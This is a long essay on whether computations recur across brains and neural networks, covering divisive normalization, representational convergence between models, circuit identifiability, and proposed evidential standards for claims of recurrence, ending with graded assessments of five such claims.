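Division can reduce redundancy without removing it, and can even increase dependence when only a few filters are involved. In *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, Bucher and Brandenburger (2022) therefore asked which inputs normalization encodes as well as possible.

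Their answer can be illustrated with a single neuron whose response to an input x, as a fraction of its maximum, is x/(1 + x). Suppose half of all inputs are below 1, 90% are below 9 and 99% are below 99. Then half of the neuron's responses are below 0.5, 90% are below 0.9 and 99% are below 0.99. The neuron uses every part of its range equally often, so it carries as much information as possible if noise is low and all firing rates use the same amount of energy. These inputs follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

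Bucher and Brandenburger proved that the same holds for a whole population of neurons. If firing more takes no extra energy, normalization is efficient if and only if the inputs follow a multivariate Pareto distribution and the equation's parameters match it. The exponent must equal the number that sets how quickly large inputs become rare, and each input's weight must shrink as that input's typical size grows. They found that this distribution described filter responses to natural images about as well as a standard model did.

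If efficient coding explains both the exponent of 1.5 in the fly's antennal lobe and the average exponent of 2 in V1, extreme inputs should be more common in the antennal lobe than in V1. An exponent of 2 is efficient for inputs that exceed ten times their median about 1% of the time, and an exponent of 1.5 is efficient for inputs that do so about 3% of the time. Researchers could test this prediction across species without fitting the normalization equation again, by measuring how often extreme inputs occur.

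The proof shows that normalization is efficient only in a limited sense. It compares normalization only with codes that obey the same limit on the population's total firing, and leaves open whether other codes would do better. The result also depends on how much energy spikes are assumed to use. Researchers could make normalization efficient for a wide range of other distributions by choosing a suitable value for this energy use, so the theory is testable only if they determine that value independently.

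### Rival explanations of why normalization is useful

Theorists have proposed several other benefits of normalization. It could keep neurons sensitive over a very wide range of inputs, so that a reward system can tell one dollar from two and also one million from two million. It could let later neurons recognise an odour at any concentration, or an orientation at any contrast. It could also select the strongest of several signals, or make a population's activity easier to decode with a weighted sum.

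A circuit may well gain several of these benefits at once, but they don't all call for the same circuit. If the purpose is to keep orientation tuning the same at every contrast, the pool should weight all orientations equally. If the purpose is to reduce redundancy, neurons with similar preferences should count for more, and some tuning curves will change shape. The evidence of unequal weights in V1 therefore favours redundancy reduction there over the view that the pool serves only to keep tuning constant. This evidence doesn't apply to the parietal neurons that respond to offers of juice, because the statistics of natural images are irrelevant to them.

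If normalization serves different purposes in different places, its recurrence needs several explanations, and evidence that it serves efficient coding in V1 would not show that it does so elsewhere.

### Do canonical computations explain without mechanisms?

The appeal to efficiency led to a dispute among philosophers of neuroscience. David Kaplan had proposed in 2011 that a computational model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of a mechanism and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. On his view, more mechanistic detail makes a better explanation, all else being equal.

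In 2014 Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that many biophysical mechanisms can carry out the same canonical neural computation, so the details of any one mechanism do little to explain why the computation is so widespread. In her view, neuroscientists do explain this, by showing that the computation encodes information efficiently. She concluded that efficient coding explanations are a separate kind, closer to explanations in evolutionary biology that show why a trait is the best available than to descriptions of mechanisms.

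Kaplan replied in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* that this conclusion rests on confusions about the scope of mechanistic explanation and about what follows when different mechanisms perform the same computation. A natural reading is that a mechanistic explanation only has to cover the systems it is about. If flies and cats compute division through different mechanisms, we need a separate explanation for each, and neither explanation is worse because the other exists.

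The drug experiments on the fly and the cat help test these arguments. We could not have predicted from efficient coding theory that blocking GABA receptors would remove most of the mask's effect in the fly but leave it in place in the cat's cortex. Kaplan's view requires a mechanism, and anyone who wants to predict what a drug or an injury will do needs one. The fly's equation comes close to meeting his standard, because Olsen and colleagues measured the total receptor activity in its denominator and blocked the inhibition that carries that activity's effect. In V1, nobody has identified what the denominator corresponds to.

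Complete accounts of the mechanisms in a fly and a cat would not explain why both ended up with something like division, so Chirimuuta is right that there is a further question. Her second premise is less secure. Showing that a code is efficient doesn't show that it exists for that reason, and neurons might perform division simply because so many of their parts tend to. Evidence that exponents and weights track the statistics of each system's inputs would support her case much more than another proof of optimality.

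### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a similar argument about artificial networks, also starting from the data. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

One argument for recurrence is, roughly, that photographs and sentences are both records of the same world. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, because each task adds constraints. Larger models can search a wider range of solutions, so they are more likely to find a good one that others have also found. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

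This argument explains why networks might hold the same information, but not why they would arrange it in the same way. A rotated copy of a representation would serve every task equally well, so the argument doesn't predict that individual neurons will match. For the same reason, Gurnee and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small doesn't count against the hypothesis. Captions also leave out most of what photographs show, so a language model and a vision model could converge only on the information that text and images share.

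Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on pairs of images and captions, and found that alignment tended to rise with capability. One of their measures, mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the k other items that each model represents most similarly to a given item. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. For 1,000 items and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

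### Stricter baselines

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two properties of large models can raise similarity scores even if the models have nothing in common.

The first is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Many global measures, including the common centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once. If two sets of activations are independent random noise with equal variance in every direction, their CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, unrelated layers would score about 0.09 if they had 100 dimensions and about 0.5 if they had 1,000.

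The second is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the scores aren't independent and the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

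Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. This correction can reverse the order of two results. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.07, while one of 0.20 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.18.

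After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the global measures. Networks still showed agreement on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on numerical similarities. To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. Their score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

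This score also generally rose with model capacity after the same kind of correction. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened at both scales. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are. They found the same pattern with models of video and text.

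The second half of that conclusion depends on how strict the distance requirement is. For each shared link, You and colleagues applied a weight that falls as the two distances diverge. At their most tolerant setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other counts for half. At the middle setting, a difference of 10% reduces the weight to less than a thousandth, and at the strictest setting a difference of 1% reduces it to almost zero. No one should expect two separately trained models to agree that closely, so the collapse at the strict settings is not very informative.

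The first half has a different weakness, since agreement between two minimum spanning trees could come largely from local neighbours, which Gröger and colleagues had already found to match. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from every item to its nearest neighbour. At most two items can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. Scoring only the remaining links would better test whether the convergence is global.

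Both studies also use a baseline of no relationship between the models, which is easy to beat. Suppose the 1,000 items fall into ten equal categories, and two models agree about the categories but nothing finer. Each item's ten neighbours would then come from the same 99 others in both models, and the score would be about 0.10, ten times the chance level. Shuffling captions only within each category would test whether the models share more than the categories. Even a convincing result would not establish that the models use the same features or circuits, because neighbours depend only on the models' responses.

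### One network, several circuits

Before researchers can establish that two networks share a circuit, they need to know which circuit each one has. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria for identifying a circuit lead to a single answer. They trained small networks on logical functions, where they could list and check every candidate explanation. Sun and Toneva summarise the result as a many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms, since several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms can fit the same circuit.

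An invented network shows how this happens. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four units and outputs yes if the weighted sum of their values is above 0.25.

| Unit | Value (negative values become 0) | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| P | a + b | 0.5 |
| Q | a + b − 1 | −1 |
| R | a − b | 0.5 |
| S | b − a | 0.5 |

Six of the 15 ways to keep one or more of these units give the right answer to every input. The two smallest are P with Q and R with S, which share no units. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour could report either one.

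Ablation doesn't resolve the question. Removing Q alone makes the network wrongly answer yes when both inputs are 1, so Q looks essential, but R and S can do the whole task by themselves. Removing any other single unit changes no answers.

Even the circuit of P and Q can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, P detects that at least one input is 1, Q detects that both are, and the network outputs yes for "at least one but not both". In the second, P counts the ones, Q subtracts two if both inputs are 1, and the network outputs yes if the result is above zero. A standard way to test such interpretations is to replace P's or Q's value with its value from another input. That test can't distinguish these two, because they predict the same output for all six possible combinations of P's and Q's values.

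Here a single network supports two descriptions, whereas the clock and pizza algorithms raised a question about two networks that might work differently. Two teams studying identical copies of this network could publish different circuits and conclude that the circuit does not recur. They could also publish the same algorithm for networks that have little else in common.

### Comparing sets of implementations

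Sun and Toneva try to avoid this problem by comparing two models without saying what algorithm either one uses. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Two models then share an interpretation if the set of models that work like the first can't be distinguished from the set of models that work like the second.

Nobody can list all the members of such a set, so Sun and Toneva sample from it:

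1. They find components that a model doesn't need for the task and alter them, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm.
2. They take two variants of model A and one of model B, and measure how well linear maps convert the activations of one into those of another.
3. They record whether the first variant of A is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of B.
4. They do the same with A and B exchanged, and repeat the whole comparison many times.

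If p is the share of trials in which A's variant is closer to its sibling, and q is the same share for B, the score is 1 − |p + q − 1|. The score is 1 for identical sets, where siblings are closer half the time, and 0 when siblings are always closer.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeated numbers. They trained 100 transformers to follow each algorithm. The transformers had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all reached at least 96% accuracy.

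Models that followed the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with repeat-finding algorithms. So the score seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related, but it provides no obvious cutoff for calling them the same.

On the indirect-object task, the score of 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia means that siblings were closer in roughly 94% of trials. But Sun and Toneva made the ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of unneeded attention heads with outputs from a sentence with the two names swapped. All ten therefore shared nearly all of the original model's weights, whereas the variants in the calibration had different weights and sizes. Siblings this alike should usually be closer to each other than to any other model, which lowers the score whatever algorithms the models use. So the high scores within each family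 are more informative than the low score between families.

They measured the distances with 200 sentences, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in a layer of these models. The distances are therefore meaningful only if the linear maps are constrained or tested on other sentences.

The score can also be high when the two sets are easy to tell apart. Suppose A's variants are scattered widely and B's sit close together in the middle of them. A variant of A would usually be nearer to B's variants than to another variant of A, so p would be near 0, while q would be near 1. The score would then be close to 1. Reporting p and q separately would show this.

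Another experiment shows why each use of the score needs its own baseline. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it labels words by part of speech. The score was 0.48 even though the tasks differ. Predictions of full stops and closing brackets scored significantly higher, as one would expect if they depend mainly on grammar.

Sun and Toneva also proved two inequalities that connect activations to algorithms. In words, they are:

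difference between algorithms ≤ spread of A's implementations + spread of B's + difference in activations + errors

difference between algorithms ≥ (difference in activations − errors) / (L + 1)

L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations. Researchers can use the second inequality to infer that algorithms differ when the activations are very different. The first is less useful for showing that algorithms are the same. If each set of implementations has a spread of 5, even identical activations guarantee only that the algorithms are within about 10 of each other.

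Both results need several assumptions. The models' outputs on the task must be close, and L must be finite. The distance between two implementations must depend only on a chosen set of components, whose values researchers can recover from the activations. Each layer and the model's output must also predict each other through linear maps. This last condition looks hard to meet in a language model. For example, a layer may represent the shop that John and Mary visited, while the prediction "Mary" reveals little about the shop. Departures from the condition add to the error terms, and if the errors are large enough, neither inequality rules anything out.

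The method also requires researchers to choose how abstractly to describe a model. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of description depends entirely on which alterations researchers treat as harmless when they make the variants. Researchers who allowed more drastic alterations would get larger sets of implementations and would probably find that more pairs of models share an interpretation.

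## Standards for claims of recurrence

Researchers can describe two systems correctly and still wrongly conclude that they share a computation. They might use one name for two different things, or search only where they expect to succeed. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have both proposed standards to prevent such errors, though mostly for claims about a single system.

### The Florence toolbox

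The participants in the 2009 Florence workshop described their shared frustration at reading that an experiment was "broadly consistent" with a theory, then realising that a slightly different design would have made it a real test. *Canonical Neural Computation* therefore proposes a "toolbox" of design principles and shared code. Experimenters would plan their measurements to separate rival models instead of fitting models afterwards. Theorists would write their models as programs that generate predictions for a particular experiment. Laboratories would share software for exploring models of gain control and a manual of good practice.

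One suggestion came from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Experimenters in this field often use the results so far to choose the most informative next stimulus, and they stop once their estimates are precise enough.

For the invented V1 neuron, the number of trials needed to tell division from subtraction depends heavily on the contrast of the test grating. With the mask present, the two models predict the same response at 20% contrast. Their predictions differ by about 2 spikes per second at 40% and by about 15 at 80%. If the variance of the spike count equals its mean, which is roughly true in the cortex, the experimenter needs about 37 one-second trials at 40% contrast, but only two at 80%, for the gap to be at least twice the standard error of the average response.

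The participants wanted formal models partly because results about "receptive fields" had become hard to compare. The term first meant the region of the retina where a spot of light makes a neuron respond. Physiologists then added other properties, such as timing, and each laboratory measured these in its own way.

### Demands on interpretability research

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. They consider a network understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets researchers predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

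Other papers focus on the link between claims and evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state exactly which quantity would answer their question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing every finding against networks that lack the supposed mechanism. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that all laboratories describe circuits in one format, listing components, connections, interventions and numerical results that a program can recheck. A common format would be especially useful for claims of recurrence, because anyone could then compare two teams' circuits part by part.

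The table lists nine standards for claims of recurrence. Some come from these sources, and others follow from what went wrong or right in particular studies.

| Standard | Origin |
|---|---|
| Name the level of sameness | Inferred from the dispute over clock and pizza networks; Joshi and colleagues propose a related step |
| Fix the specification before looking in a new system | Inferred from the fly experiment and the change from cosets to approximate cosets |
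| Predict untried conditions | Sharkey and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
| Compare rivals of equal flexibility | Rival models from the Florence workshop; equal flexibility inferred from the study of rewards |
| Use a null baseline | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Barez and colleagues |
| Intervene | Joshi and colleagues; Barez and colleagues |
| Name the reference class | Extended from the advice in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* to state a claim's scope |
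| Report systems where the motif was absent | Extended from the criticism of selective reporting by Barez and colleagues |
| Count independent cases | Comparative biology, anthropology and linguistics |

### Saying what recurs before looking for it

Naming the level at which two systems match prevents researchers from showing a match at one level and claiming it at another. Joshi and colleagues point out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can each refer to different quantities in different papers. Many neuroscientists use David Marr's scheme, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises as the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. This scheme leaves out the weakest kind of match, where only the systems' responses match.

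A precise claim also allows predictions that a vague one can't. Because *Polymorphism Is Rotation* specifies sameness up to a rotation, it can predict that tools applied to activations, such as sparse autoencoders, will transfer between seeds better than tools applied to weights, once researchers correct for the rotation.

Researchers should write the specification down before they examine the new system, or they may loosen it until the system fits. The specification should include the equation or test, how far the constants may vary, and what result would count as a failure. Psychologists adopted a similar practice, pre-registration, after many of their findings failed to replicate. Pre-registration would take little effort in interpretability, where a team could publish its specification before downloading the next model.

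This standard applies to the claim that a computation recurs, which came after normalization was first proposed. Heeger tested his model in 1992 against recordings that were already published, but nobody could have specified what to look for in the fly until someone had fitted an equation to data from the cat. The fly experiment of 2010 met the standard. The Florence participants are somewhat open to the criticism that they did not, because they were already calling normalization canonical a year before that experiment.

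### Predictions, rivals and baselines

Predicting results under untried conditions guards against mistaking two correlated properties for one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors or other men. On that data, a neuron that responds to "doctor" in one model would have exactly the same activity as a neuron that responds to "male" in another. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish them.

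The same problem can arise within one model. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified using chat-formatted text, but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* therefore proposes that every confirmed claim should also pass its tests on inputs unlike the original ones.

Comparing an equation with equally flexible rivals keeps researchers from crediting it for a fit that many equations could achieve. The study of parietal neurons and juice included one rival with no term for the other rewards on offer, so it could not have fit the data best. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to flexibility, so researchers can also generate artificial data from each rival and fit all the models to it. If the normalization equation fits data generated by the subtraction model almost as well as the subtraction model itself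 does, its good fit to real neurons is weak evidence for division.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a well-known demonstration of why researchers need a null baseline. In 2009, a team scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of tests, it found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could still predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers.

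Two untrained networks could also seem to share features, so researchers who match features between trained models should run the same procedure on untrained ones and report the difference. The untrained comparison shows how much of the match comes from the architecture and the inputs. A comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels helps show whether the match depends on the task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random baselines are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since a result that is no better than chance beats all 20 only one time in 21. That is enough for a single claim but not for a whole dictionary, because about 1,560 of 32,768 features would beat their baselines by luck.

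### Interventions, and how much more to ask of networks

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions, which asks whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a different activation would have changed the output for one particular input. Evidence that is enough to answer one question is not by itself enough to answer the next. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, so only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two attention heads can behave identically on ordinary text but differently when a researcher alters the signals they receive.

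An intervention needs its own controls. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the removal of a circuit with the removal of random sets of components of the same size, and testing whether the circuit works alone and whether removing it damages unrelated behaviours. To support a claim of recurrence, researchers should make the same intervention in each system and check for the specific effect expected if the systems share the computation.

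Finding the same circuit in two systems does not show that either has only one circuit for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. Two teams would then be less likely to mistake a difference in which explanation they picked for a difference between networks.

It is fair to ask for more evidence from people who study artificial networks, because they can copy a network and record all of it. Sharkey and colleagues note that such access is impossible in biological systems. A physiologist also can't randomise a monkey's synapses and record again. Several of the recommended baselines for artificial networks take no more than a single pass through the model.

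However, this only affects what we can reasonably expect of researchers. Evidence from an experiment on a monkey is no stronger because a better experiment was impossible. The advantage also shrinks for the largest commercial models, since outside researchers usually can't obtain their weights.

### Where the claim should hold, and where it failed

A good claim of recurrence states which architectures, sizes and training data it covers, or which species and brain areas. Without this reference class, "induction heads recur in language models" could refer to five seeds of one small model or to every language model anyone will build, and readers could mistake evidence about the first for evidence about the second. The claim can also state what should vary within the class, as Trott did when he separated the timing of an attention head from its position.

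Researchers then have to report the members of the class that lacked the motif, since a list of successes doesn't show how common it is. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often present selected examples and omit failures. Neuroscientists have a similar temptation. The Florence participants thought they had to assume that the number of canonical mechanisms was limited, and hopefully small, because otherwise understanding the brain would be a task of "staggering complexity". That assumption is a reasonable guide for research, but a field that starts from it has even more need to record its failures.

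Even if researchers find a motif in all 20 independent systems they test, they can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 14% of the class lacks it.

Such demands could stifle a young field if journals refused every paper that fell short. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) offers a checklist that includes precise definitions and falsifiable claims, but acknowledges that perhaps no single paper will meet every item. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that researchers follow minimum practices or, where they can't, estimate the uncertainty of their claims. These are sensible compromises. Olah and colleagues labelled their claim of universality speculative, which allowed others to test it without mistaking it for a result.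 The greater danger is that later papers will cite a speculative claim as established.

A more serious problem is that the full set of evaluations could be too expensive for large studies, as Barez and colleagues admit. But different teams can meet different standards, as long as they all test the same specification.

### Counting independent cases

The estimate of 14% assumed 20 independent systems, but brains and models are rarely independent. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces it to 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies share customs partly because they have a common history. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same problem in languages, which may resemble each other because they have a common ancestor or because their speakers were in contact.

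In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that ignoring the family tree of species makes results look more significant than they are. Suppose ten species with strong normalization all live in bright habitats, and ten with weak normalization all live in dim ones. If the species were independent, the probability of this match occurring by chance would be 1 in 184,756. But if each group inherited both its normalization and its habitat from a single ancestor, there are only two independent cases, and the probability is 1 in 2.

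Normalization in the visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice may count as little more than one independent case, because these animals probably inherited a visual cortex from a common ancestor. The areas of a single cortex are not independent either, since they share genes and rules of development. The fly's antennal lobe and the monkey's V1 are a much better pair for showing independent recurrence. Their different mechanisms also suggest that normalization arose separately in each, though an inherited computation could change its mechanism over time.

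Even if the circuits evolved separately in flies and monkeys, common ancestry could still help explain why both use normalization, because both inherited many of the parts that may tend to produce division. This shared inheritance is compatible with the claim that normalization is widespread, but it weakens the argument that normalization evolved repeatedly because it is useful.

Artificial networks depend on each other in several ways. Models from one family usually differ in size but share an architecture and training data. A fine-tuned model starts with the weights of the original, so a circuit found in both may have formed only once. Developers also train some models on text written by other models.

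A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose differences between families account for a share ρ of all the variation between models. Then n models from one family provide as much information about models in general as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, 20 models from one family provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, while 20 split evenly across five families provide about as much as 5.9.

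Comparative researchers keep related cases in their analyses. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) builds the family tree into the statistical model, so that languages from large and small families, and languages without known relatives, can all contribute. Researchers could do the same with AI models whose origins are on record. But the method ignores contact between lineages, which is common in AI, where developers copy each other's architectures and collect much of their training text from the same web pages.

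Researchers can also train models to test whether a circuit comes from the data, first varying the architecture while keeping the data fixed, then doing the reverse. Shared architecture isn't a flaw when the claim is that a circuit forms regardless of the seed, because models that differ only in seed are the right test of that claim.

### Division that engineers built in

Most transformers divide by pooled activity in two places. Layer normalization takes the activations at one position in the text, subtracts their average from each one, and divides by a measure of their overall size. If d_i is what remains of unit i's activation after the subtraction, N is the number of units and ε is a small constant, the output y_i satisfies

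y_i² = N d_i² / (Nε + Σ_k d_k²)

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2, a maximum of N and Nε in place of σ². The network then rescales each output by a learned amount. The equation also appears in softmax, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, which is the normalization equation with σ set to zero.

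If a researcher recorded from transformers as physiologists record from V1, the divisive normalization equation would fit layer normalization perfectly in every model that uses it. These fits would show nothing about what networks learn, because engineers built the division into the architecture. All of them would count as one design decision that many developers copied.

Engineers' decision to include division in a network may be weak evidence that division is useful, since they keep the steps that make networks train well. But the decision is not fully independent of neuroscience. AlexNet includes a step that divides each unit's response by the activity of other units at the same position, and its designers described this step as inspired by inhibition between real neurons.

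The constant also differs between brains and transformers. In the invented V1 neuron, the constant σ is 20% contrast, in the middle of the useful range, so the response still depends on contrast. In layer normalization, engineers usually make the constant ε so small that doubling all the activations barely changes the output.

Finding learned normalization would take a different experiment. Researchers could train networks without any built-in division and test whether one input still suppresses the response to another as the equation predicts. In ordinary transformers, they could look for a pool in which similar features suppress each other most, as seems to happen in V1. Layer normalization gives every unit in its pool the same weight, so a selective pool would have to come at least partly from learned weights.

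Many recurring circuits are partly built in and partly learned. Engineers did not design induction heads, but attention makes it easy for a network to learn to find and copy a token. When Olsson and colleagues made this even easier by blending the keys of neighbouring tokens, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. A recurring circuit may therefore reflect the architecture as well as the data, and researchers can separate the two influences only by changing the architecture.

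This supports the objection that canonical computations may be the wrong model for circuits that form in training. Engineers already build in general operations such as weighted sums and division, so the network mostly has to learn what is specific to the data. Evolution can also reuse a developmental programme to build a second cortical area, but training can't copy a working circuit from one transformer layer to another, so a network that needs the same operation in two layers usually has to learn it twice. There is therefore less reason to expect a short list of reusable modules in the learned weights than in the brain. This affects what interpretability researchers should look for, but it doesn't change the standards of evidence.

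### Five claims graded

Each grade applies to a claim at one level of sameness and for one reference class. "Strong" means that researchers tested the claim in suitably varied systems and with tests it could easily have failed. "Moderate" means that an important test is missing or hard to interpret. "Weak" means that the evidence is mostly resemblance, though the claim may still be true.

| Claim | Level and reference class | Main support | Main gap | Grade |
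|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalization | Computation, in fly smell and mammalian vision | Predictions for new odours without refitting; fits in V1 over a wide range of contrasts | The exact equation may differ | Strong |
| Linear filtering | Approximate computation, in sensory areas | Filters measured with one kind of stimulus predict some responses to another | Almost any smooth system looks linear over a short range | Moderate |
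| Curve detectors | Responses, in image classifiers | Similar units in four architectures | Full tests in only one model; no null baseline | Weak |
| Induction heads | Computation, in transformers with at least two layers | Random-token tests in many models; ablations in small ones | Little causal evidence in large models | Strong |
| Modular-addition algorithm | Algorithm, in small networks of the tested designs | Sums of waves can replace many neurons; results hold across many seeds | Researchers loosened the description after early results | Moderate |

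The claim that normalization occurs throughout the brain would get a lower grade, because the evidence from outside the sensory systems is weaker. A claim that it relies on the same mechanism across species would fail, because the drug experiments gave different results in the fly and the cat.

Induction heads get a strong grade partly because Olsson and colleagues reported that they were absent from one-layer models, as the two-head circuit predicts. The random-token test also works unchanged in any language model, so different teams can test the same specification. The claim that the algorithm recurs would get a lower grade, because GPT-2 seems to have at least two ways to perform induction. The claim that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models would also get a lower grade.

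Curve detectors have the lowest grade, although the evidence about them in InceptionV1 is excellent. The grade could change quickly, because six of the seven arguments could be repeated in another network without retraining, and the seventh would only require setting some weights by hand.

Linear filtering is probably the most widespread of the five computations, but its grade is only moderate because finding it is seldom surprising. The grade applies only to brains.

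The grade for modular addition is moderate because it is unclear how much the shared description rules out, not because of doubt about how individual networks work. The grade would rise if a stricter definition of approximate cosets, fixed in advance, also fitted networks that don't arrange the numbers in circles.
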